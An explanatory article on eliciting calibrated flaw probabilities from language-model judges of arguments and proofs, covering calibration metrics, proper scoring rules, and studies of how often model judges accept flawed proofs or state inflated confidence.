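# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from language models that judge whether an argument is flawed

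## What is a calibrated probability that an argument is flawed?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and people now use such programs to check reasoning, such as a student's proof, a syllogism, or the steps another model wrote to reach an answer. A model used this way, called a judge, can return either a verdict or a probability that the argument contains a flaw. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the arguments are flawed. For example, about 70% of the arguments to which it assigns a probability of 70% should turn out to be flawed. The probabilities that models write are often poorly calibrated, even when measurements of their internal activity separate flawed from sound reasoning well. Whether a probability is a good one also depends on what it is a probability of, which a request for "confidence" alone doesn't specify.

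Take a short argument that if 3 divides n², for a whole number n, then 3 divides n:

1. Suppose 3 divides n², which is n × n.
2. Whenever a number divides a product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them.
3. So 3 divides n.

A judge reads these lines and writes "90% sound". Step 2 is false because 6 divides 36, which is 4 × 9, but divides neither 4 nor 9. The rule does hold for prime numbers, and 3 is prime, so the final claim is still true. Errors in proofs this short are easy to miss. Weber (2008) describes a study in which Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates purported proofs of this claim, and the students at first did no better than chance at judging whether the proofs were valid.

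### Four events behind one number

The 90% could concern any of four events: some step is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, the conclusion is false, or a competent marker would reject the argument. In the divisibility argument, a step is wrong, but the conclusion still follows, because if step 2 were true, step 3 would be too. The conclusion is also true. A strict marker might fail the argument, while a lenient one might write "you mean a prime" and pass it. The remaining 10% is therefore much too low as the chance of a wrong step and too high as the chance of a false conclusion.

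According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. If step 2 counts as a premise, the divisibility argument is valid but unsound. The encyclopedia also gives an example of an invalid argument with true premises. It concludes that John Paul II is a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and he lives there too. Every sentence in it was true during his papacy, but the conclusion does not follow, since the same form of argument would show that anyone who lives at the Vatican is a pope.

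A flaw is a step that is false or does not follow, so that the argument as given does not establish its conclusion. The definition covers both kinds of failure because someone who wants to rely on an argument cares about both. Step 2 is such a flaw, and the judge missed it. One miss does not show that the judge's probabilities are miscalibrated, because if "90% sound" is calibrated, one in ten of the arguments that receive it should be flawed.

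### Why the final answer is the wrong label

Testing a judge requires many arguments with known labels. The easiest label to obtain is whether the final answer is right, but that is the wrong event to measure, because a flawed argument can reach a right answer. If 4 replaces 3 in the argument above, the conclusion becomes false, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. Labeling by the conclusion would mark the argument about 3 as sound and the argument about 4 as flawed, although both have the error in the same line.

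Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map is a famous example of a flawed argument for a true conclusion. He published it in 1879 and won great acclaim for it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, and Percy Heawood exposed the defect only in 1890. Appel and Haken proved the theorem in 1976. A label based on whether the conclusion is true would mark Kempe's argument as sound, and competent markers would have done the same for the first eleven years.

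Solutions written by models can have right answers far more often than sound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions to 146 competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. About half of the 117 right answers rested on sound reasoning, and none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. A calibrated judge's probabilities must average to the base rate, which is the share of arguments that are flawed. A judge perfectly calibrated against the final answers would therefore give an average flaw probability of about 20% here, while the graders found flaws in about 60% of the solutions.

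The gap looks much smaller in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which labels the final answer and the first false step separately in 237 solutions to physics questions. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and the solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answer was wrong in 83 solutions, all of which contained an error. Another 24 had a right answer and a false step, but the argument for the answer substantively failed in only 2 of them. Of the other 22 errors, eight were in an exploratory branch or were later repaired by the model, seven were false remarks that the answer did not need, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the answer unchanged. The base rate is therefore 45% for "some step is false" and 35% for "the answer is wrong", so no single set of probabilities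 can be calibrated for both.

Half of the right answers had unsound reasoning in one study and 24 of 154 had a false step in the other, but better models may not explain the whole difference, because the studies counted errors differently. The graders of Guo and colleagues counted logical gaps and unjustified conclusions as errors. The rubric of Yeadon and colleagues excuses an omitted derivation or an unsupported but plausible claim, as long as it leads to nothing false. By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses an audit prompt that lists guessing and skipped steps among the flaws. Whether a terse proof passes could therefore depend on the rubric, even if every line is true.

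Expert markers don't share a single standard either. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who accepted it usually stood by their verdict even after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting it. In the physics study, the human annotators and a separate group of AI annotators agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of solutions, but they agreed on whether the solution contained any error in only 79.3%.

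Disagreement of this size limits what anyone can learn about calibration. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, whether the argument is flawed or sound. Arguments with a true 95% chance of a flaw will then be labeled "flawed" only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and a perfectly calibrated judge will look overconfident.

A judge can also reach the right verdict on the wrong grounds. Weber mentions thirteen mathematics undergraduates who assessed a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of those six had legitimate mathematical reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), who present a set of solutions with errors marked by experts in *FindTheFlaws*, complain that most research on overseeing AI checks only the verdict and not whether the judge found the real problem. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model grading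 a student's solution solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer, and missed that the steps were scrambled. A probability from such a judge is about whether the conclusion is correct, even if the prompt asked whether the argument is flawed.

A prompt can name the event whose probability it asks for. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that "the solution contains at least one genuine error", and supplied a rubric for what counts as one. If the prompt doesn't name the event, an answer such as "90% sound" could be a mark out of 100 rather than a probability. Other set-ups ask for a verdict and the confidence that it is right, which must be converted into the probability of a flaw. "Flawed" with 80% confidence becomes 0.8, and "sound" with 80% confidence becomes 0.2.

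### Where a model's numbers come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every list in the light of the text before it. The list at one token and one layer is a hidden state. From the final hidden state of the last token, the output layer computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

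P(next token is w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

When a prompt asks for a probability, the model generates its stated confidence, such as "90", in the same way it generates any other text. A token probability is read directly from the output layer. One can give the model the argument and the question "Does this contain a flaw?" and read the probability it assigns to "yes". Nothing in the mechanism makes the stated confidence and the token probability agree. The token probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer gets a different probability after a differently worded prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) focuses on this effect.

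A probe uses the hidden states themselves. It is a small classifier, usually a linear one, which multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples with known labels and leave the model unchanged. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to judges' hidden states at the last token, labelling each example by whether the judge's verdict was correct.

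A probe predicts whatever event its labels record, so probes can have the same problem as final answers. For example, the probes in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question will disagree, which differs from whether they are wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Even a probe that predicts well may be picking up the wording of the question rather than anything the model has worked out. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the earliest probe that predicted usefully did no better than a classifier that used only the words in the question.

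### Calibration is not discrimination

Write y = 1 for a flawed argument and y = 0 for a sound one, and let p be the judge's probability of a flaw. The judge is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p that it uses,

P(y = 1 | p) = p

Few arguments share exactly the same p in practice, so testers group those with similar values, often in ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the groups:

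ECE = Σ_b (N_b / N) × |mean p in group b − share flawed in group b|

Here N_b is the number of arguments in group b and N the number in all. Discrimination is a separate property, how well the scores rank flawed arguments above sound ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of correctly ordered pairs, with half credit for ties, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it:

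AUROC = P(p_flawed > p_sound) + ½ P(p_flawed = p_sound)

for one flawed and one sound argument drawn at random. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Suppose 60 of 200 arguments are flawed. Judge A gives every argument a 0.3 probability of being flawed, while Judge B gives 0.6 to each flawed argument and 0.4 to each sound one.

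| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| p for the 60 flawed arguments | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| p for the 140 sound arguments | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Judge A has no calibration error, since 30% of the arguments that get 0.3 are flawed, but it gives both arguments in every pair the same probability. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.7² + 140 × 0.3²) / 200 = 0.21. Judge B orders every pair correctly, but each of its probabilities is off by 0.4, so its ECE is 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16.

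B is easy to repair, since replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 makes it perfect on every measure. In practice the replacement values have to come from labelled examples, and they may be wrong for a set with a different base rate. A cannot be repaired this way because it gives all 200 arguments the same score, 0.3. Any rescaling gives them all the same new score, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. As Kim and Kang note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling cannot improve. A judge that ranks arguments well but is poorly calibrated is therefore a far more promising starting point than a calibrated judge that cannot rank them.

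The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy pulls them apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of flawed arguments in each group and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, and does not depend on the judge. With r = 0.3, uncertainty is 0.21. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, so Judge A gets 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 and Judge B gets 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.16. Judge B's resolution equals the uncertainty, which is as high as it can be.

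Milder versions of the two judges appear in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 factual and mathematical questions, which open models from the Qwen2.5 family answered correctly 28% of the time. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, its calibrated values never rose above 0.5. These models had at most 7 billion parameters and rated answers, not arguments, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to judging arguments, but ECE can still favor the less informative signal there.

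### Scores that reward an honest number

Suppose the evidence available to a judge supports a flaw probability of q, and the judge reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it vanishes when p = q. With q = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 0. A scoring rule is strictly proper when the honest probability is the unique best report, as it is here. The plain distance |p − y| is not strictly proper. It rewards false certainty, because with q = 0.3 its average penalty is 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 0.

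Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. It penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as the judge approaches certainty in the wrong answer. Two proper rules can rank two imperfect judges differently, however much data there is, so choosing a rule is partly a choice about which errors matter. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest, but the rules can do this only where the score has consequences. Asking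 for a probability in a prompt creates no such consequences, but training can, as when Radharapu and colleagues fitted their probes by minimising the Brier score.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A judge with enough evidence to sort every argument correctly could still score a perfect zero if it ignored that evidence and gave the base rate every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports AUROC for this reason.

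The ECE also depends on how the probabilities are binned. If all of Judge B's probabilities go into one wide bin, their mean is 0.46 and the share flawed is 0.30, so the ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.16 even though the judge hasn't changed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel entirely within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. Suppose 50 arguments get 0.42 and 60% of them are flawed, while another 50 get 0.48 and 30% are flawed. Each probability is off by 0.18, yet the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 has a mean of 0.45 and a share flawed of 0.45. Very narrow bins can instead make the ECE too high. If Judge A's probabilities differed in the fifth decimal and each argument had its own bin, the ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.42, because the share flawed in each bin would be either 0 or 1.

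*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. The number of bins can change the result of a comparison. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, a probe on hidden states looks clearly worse calibrated than stated confidence with 15 bins (0.050 against 0.037) but about equal with 10 (0.034 against 0.033).

### What the number is for

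One use of a calibrated probability is to decide which arguments a person should check. Suppose a check takes a reviewer one hour and always finds any flaw, while a missed flaw adds twenty hours of work later. If p is the probability that an argument is flawed, checking it saves time on average when 20p is more than 1, or p is above 0.05. Under this rule, the reviewer checks all 200 arguments when using Judge B's raw probabilities and wastes 140 hours, even though B ranked the arguments perfectly. After the correction, the reviewer checks only 60. With Judge A, the reviewer also checks all 200, which is the right decision because A distinguishes so little between flawed and sound arguments.

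Calibration matters less when the reviewer's time is fixed in advance. With exactly 60 hours, the reviewer can start at the top of B's list and find all 60 flaws, even using B's raw probabilities, while 60 arguments picked from A's list would contain about 18. But A is better for estimating how many of the 200 arguments are flawed, because its probabilities add up to the correct total of 60, while B's raw probabilities add up to 92.

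The other main use is weighting. Radharapu and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model, the training can give uncertain verdicts less influence. Someone who combines several judges' probabilities for one argument can do the same. Overconfidence distorts the combined result more than the gap in percentages would suggest. A judge that writes 0.99 where 0.7 would be calibrated gives odds of 99 to 1 instead of roughly 2.3 to 1, and multiplying the odds from several independent judges carries that forty-fold exaggeration into the result.

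## How reliable are yes-or-no verdicts on arguments?

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it whether an argument is sound or flawed. By late 2025, the best models agreed with human graders of competition proofs about as often as the graders agreed with each other. But they also accepted wrong proofs often enough to mislead anyone relying on their verdicts where sound proofs are rare.

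### Agreement with human graders

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen graders, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. Their guidelines set out which omissions were acceptable. About a tenth of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If both graders err independently at the same rate p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so each is wrong about 5% of the time.

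Language models then judged 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, matched the human label 89.3% of the time with one verdict per proof and 90.8% of the time with the majority of five verdicts. Voting helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more (85.4% to 88.1%) but did not help GPT-4.1 (61.4% to 60.8%), which scored below the 64% that rejecting every proof would have achieved.

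The 90.4% and 89.3% figures measure agreement between fallible judges, not accuracy. If the graders are right 95% of the time and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of theirs, 89.3% agreement means that GPT-5 is right about 94% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because most disagreements between graders arose when one of them overlooked an error, and a model may well overlook the same errors.

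A judge can also reach some of this agreement without following the mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs. It scored 75.3% on the same test set, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 70.6%. Even a crude rule scored 65% by accepting a proof only if it contained a row of three hyphens and the problem didn't mention a triangle. The rule works because models often got geometry wrong, while OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, tended to separate sections with hyphens. These results don't show that GPT-5 relied on such cues, but a score in the 70s on this test is weak evidence that a judge can check a proof.

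Some models are also less reliable when they judge their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the graders on 76.9% of its own proofs, against 85% to 88% for proofs by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did worst on their own proofs, though Qwen3 did not.

### Forty-eight wrong proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues also report a much smaller test, which they ran because they wanted to automate their grading. They had used GPT-OSS, a weaker model than GPT-5, to generate 24 candidate proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them.

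The paper reports the accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%, so GPT-5 accepted 14.6% of the flawed proofs. With so few proofs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 27%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the proofs concern the same two problems.

Neither a reference solution in the prompt nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed the problem. If GPT-5 had an independent 14.6% chance of accepting each proof on each attempt, a majority of five would accept only about 2.5% of them, or roughly one of the 48. So GPT-5 was probably repeating the same mistakes on the same proofs, and more samples from the same judge can't remove those. The reference solution also had little effect in the larger test, where GPT-5's agreement went from 89.3% to 89.0%.

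*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a later model, GPT-5.4, on 21 research-level proofs. When GPT-5.4 judged whole proofs, it missed the flaws embedded in the ten invalid ones. It also rejected valid proofs, citing nonexistent gaps or notation that mathematicians normally leave unexplained. These failures recurred across repeated trials.

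### University proofs and expert-marked errors

Flawed proofs were accepted far more often in a test of university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. They recruited 48 experts with doctoral-level training to label the answers, each working in their own field. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Marks had six levels from 0 to 1, and an answer passed with 0.9 or more, which allows small lapses of exposition.

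The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that figure, passing 72.2%, but this was partly because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all proofs, which implies that it accepted about 91% of those the experts had passed.

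These rates are much higher than GPT-5's 14.6%, but the proofs differ too. Many of the proofs that the experts failed were near misses, given 0.75 because the argument was mostly sound but had a subtle, fatal gap. These are presumably harder to reject than proofs that go badly wrong. The models' leniency also depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 above the experts', while in complex analysis DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts by about 0.15, apparently because they penalised steps that specialists take for granted. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' about equally well under the normal rubric (0.69) and a stricter one (0.67).

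The FindTheFlaws collection of Recchia and colleagues extends beyond mathematics and has five parts:

| Part | Arguments | Source of the flaws | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to 95 mathematics and science questions | GPT-4 inserted errors into experts' solutions | The researchers reviewed and corrected each one |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes, on questions chosen to be hard for it | Two clinicians and an answer key; 222 questions counted as reliable |
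| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts checked every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler | Experts, most with doctorates |
| Python650 | 648 short programs | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half of them | Test cases and two programmers |

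The models tested date from early 2025 or before. On the science questions, GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did, but it was much worse than they were at naming the error. Both models and people had the most trouble with explanations that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. When such explanations were about code, human annotators named the same error as the reference label only 26% of the time. This low agreement may be due as much to the labels as to the annotators, since one explanation can contain several faults.

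Human experts were not always better than the models. The one clinician who judged the medical answers recognised only 44% of the flawed ones, and almost every model did better than the clinician overall. On Lojban grammar, an expert judged 92% of sentences correctly, and all the models did much worse.

### Results from 2026

The scores from 2025 no longer show how well the best models perform, though later tests of proof grading have not produced dramatically higher ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared model judges with human pass-or-fail grades on 200 olympiad proofs, giving the judges a reference solution each time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans in 85.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84.0%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%.

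Recent models, too, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an olympiad proof contained an error in 88.3% of cases, but it gave a fully correct answer, including the location of the first error, in only 72.3%. On university textbook proofs, the figures were 87% and 75%.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a different set of 48 solutions to USAMO 2025 problems, made by inserting errors into correct proofs. The judges had to give a grade from 0 to 7, which is harder than giving a verdict. Two human experts reached 0.76 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model reached 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution, and no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Taking the most common of sixteen grades helped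 only slightly, although the sampling settings kept the sixteen attempts similar.

All of these judges predate the second half of 2026. The closest evidence for newer models comes from flawed problems, which are easier to detect than a flawed step deep in a proof. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs 30 consistent engineering problems with flawed twins and doesn't warn the models that any may be flawed. GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 flawed twins. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 20, and it often missed the flaw even when it could solve the consistent version, rejecting the flawed twin in only 10 of those 19 pairs. GPT-6 Astra's result makes it likely that the newest models judge proofs better than the ones with published scores, but how much better is unclear.

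### What an accepted proof is worth

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound proofs and 14.6% of flawed ones. The second figure is GPT-5's rate on the 48 wrong proofs. The first is an assumption, since that test contained no sound proofs, but it is not far from the 91% implied for GPT-5.2 Pro on university mathematics. If a share s of the proofs is sound, then

P(flawed | accepted) = 0.146(1 − s) / [0.146(1 − s) + 0.95s]

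With 1,000 proofs, half of them sound, the judge accepts 475 sound proofs and 73 flawed ones, so about 13% of the accepted proofs are flawed. If only 50 of the 1,000 are sound, the same judge, with the same error rates, accepts 48 sound proofs and 139 flawed ones, so about 75% of the accepted proofs are flawed.

| Share of proofs that are sound | Chance of a flaw if accepted | Chance of a flaw if rejected |
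|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 38.1% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 74.5% | 99.7% |

Base rates do vary this much. Dekoninck and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation in which no model solved more than 5% of a large set of IMO-level problems. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Its graders still checked every solution by hand because they didn't trust a jury of models to be unbiased. In research, the share of correct arguments can be low again. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes two mathematicians who found that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments in their project were incorrect. Judges are also weaker on research-level solutions, where the four models that Son and colleagues tested had AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.71.

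Real data include a case similar to the low end of the table. Mahdavi and colleagues used a Qwen3 model to judge recent competition proofs, of which at most about 18% were sound. With the Open Proof Corpus prompt, the model accepted nearly every sound proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were sound.

A judge's rejections deserve distrust when the work comes from a highly capable model. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether mathematical statements had been translated faithfully into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For 11% of the statements, it rejected a translation by GPT-6 Astra that Lean had accepted. The paper estimates that at most one of these rejected translations contained a real error, assuming that its review catches GPT-6 Astra's errors as reliably as it caught earlier ones.

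The calculation is easiest to reuse in terms of odds. An acceptance by the judge in the table divides the odds of a flaw by about 6.5 (0.95/0.146), and a rejection multiplies them by about 17 (0.854/0.05). These multipliers vary because the judge's acceptance rates change with the field and with how subtle the errors are. The final odds also depend on the odds before the verdict. With GPT-5.2 Pro's rates on university proofs, for example, 29% of accepted proofs would be flawed if half of all the proofs were sound, and 89% would be if only 5% were sound.

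The same verdict from the same judge therefore warrants very different probabilities in different settings, which can call for different actions. The reviewer described earlier saves time by checking any argument with more than a 5% chance of a flaw. When 98% of the proofs are sound, this reviewer can skip the ones the judge accepts. When only half are sound, the reviewer needs to check every proof, whatever the verdict.

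A yes-or-no verdict also fixes how strict the judge is. Users can change this by rewriting the prompt or requiring more judges to agree, but each method offers only a few settings, and a new prompt means judging everything again. A stricter prompt raised the share of sound proofs among those the Qwen3 judge accepted from 23% to 58%, but the judge then rejected 13% of the sound proofs. Grayzel found a similar trade-off with three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. When a majority had to accept a proof, 74% of the accepted proofs were good, and the panel accepted 91% of the good ones. When all three had to accept, 86% of the accepted proofs were good, but the panel accepted only 78% of the good ones. With a graded score for each argument, a user could move the cut-off freely and adjust the probabilities when the base rate changes.

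## What happens when a model is asked to state a number?

The easiest way to get a graded score from a judge model is to ask it to state a number. Most models comply, but small models and older ones tend to give almost the same high number whatever they are rating. Some large models from 2026 use much more of the scale. Most of the evidence comes from answers to factual questions, and the few tests on proofs and other written reasoning have had mixed results.

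In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems. They set each target number to GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem, and the trained model stayed moderately calibrated on types it had not been trained on. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed that prompting could work without this training. When chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered factual questions, their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities.

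The stated numbers are better than token probabilities, but they are still not good. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried a range of prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that these helped modestly, but the models remained overconfident. Podolak and Verma (2025) recount in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and then, on a second try, a different answer with 95%.

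### Prompts and replies

The simplest prompts add one sentence to the task. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave models trivia questions with the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." The models typically gave an answer and a confidence of 95% or more.

Other prompts define the scale. The prompt in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number, and explains that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. A reply looks like {"answer": "A", "probability": 75}. Podolak and Verma's prompt adds a warning, "Try not to overestimate your confidence." When they asked DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, it reasoned for several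 paragraphs, considered Oxford, and ended with "Final Answer: Cambridge. Confidence: 95%".

A model can also be asked to choose a verbal label instead of stating a number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, and ten labels ranging from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The model must return one label without explanation.

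Some researchers ask for a rating and convert it to a probability themselves. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had judges rate their confidence in a verdict from 1 to 10, then subtracted 1 and divided by 9. A 9 becomes 0.89, and a 5 becomes 0.44. But a judge choosing between two verdicts should never be less than 50% confident in the one it picks, so a 5 probably doesn't mean 44% confidence, and even a perfect judge would never use the lower half of the scale. Asking for the probability of a flaw avoids this problem, because the answer can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%.

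Sometimes a model's reply yields no usable number. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a survey of 33 models, found that the software reading GPT-oss-120B's replies had failed to extract a confidence from 980 of 1,500 answers. Each time, the software recorded 50 without flagging the failure. The records therefore made the model look often unsure, although none of those 50s came from the model.

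### How the numbers fail

The most common fault is that models state high confidence for most of their answers. In Cacioli's survey, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test. High numbers are a problem when accuracy is much lower, but a model that is right 95% of the time should usually write something near 95. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.78.

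Many models also use very few distinct values. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest in the survey, wrote exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. In older data that Cacioli reanalysed, Qwen1.5-7B used at most six different values on any of ten tests. This limits where a reviewer can set a cut-off. If a judge writes only 90, 95 or 100, there are at most two useful cut-offs, and arguments that get the same number can't be separated.

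The third fault is that the number may hardly change when the model is wrong. AUROC in the survey ranged from 0.50, which is guessing, to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. The models in the upper part of that range rank their answers usefully, but often through differences within the top tenth of the scale. Cacioli tested whether confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones at fixed cut-offs. With the cut-off at 50, 24 of the 33 models failed, mostly because they almost never stated a confidence below 50. At 90 or 95, 28 or 29 passed, although passing only required doing measurably better than chance. A stated confidence of 85 can therefore be a sign of error, and finding the right cut-off requires labelled examples.

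### Seven small models at the ceiling

Cacioli's saturation study shows all of these faults together. Cacioli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, answered 524 questions from TriviaQA. Each model always chose its most probable next token rather than sampling at random.

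On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of the answers with a readable number. This share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. Accuracy was far lower, between 59% and 76% for the five models whose figures the paper compares across prompts.

The study also tried the scale of ten labels, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt is the likely cause. The instruction to rate how likely "the answer above" was to be correct came before the model had answered anything, and the prompt also didn't allow reasoning. *Causal Evidence* uses the same labels after the model has answered, so the wording makes sense there. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against labelled scales in general.

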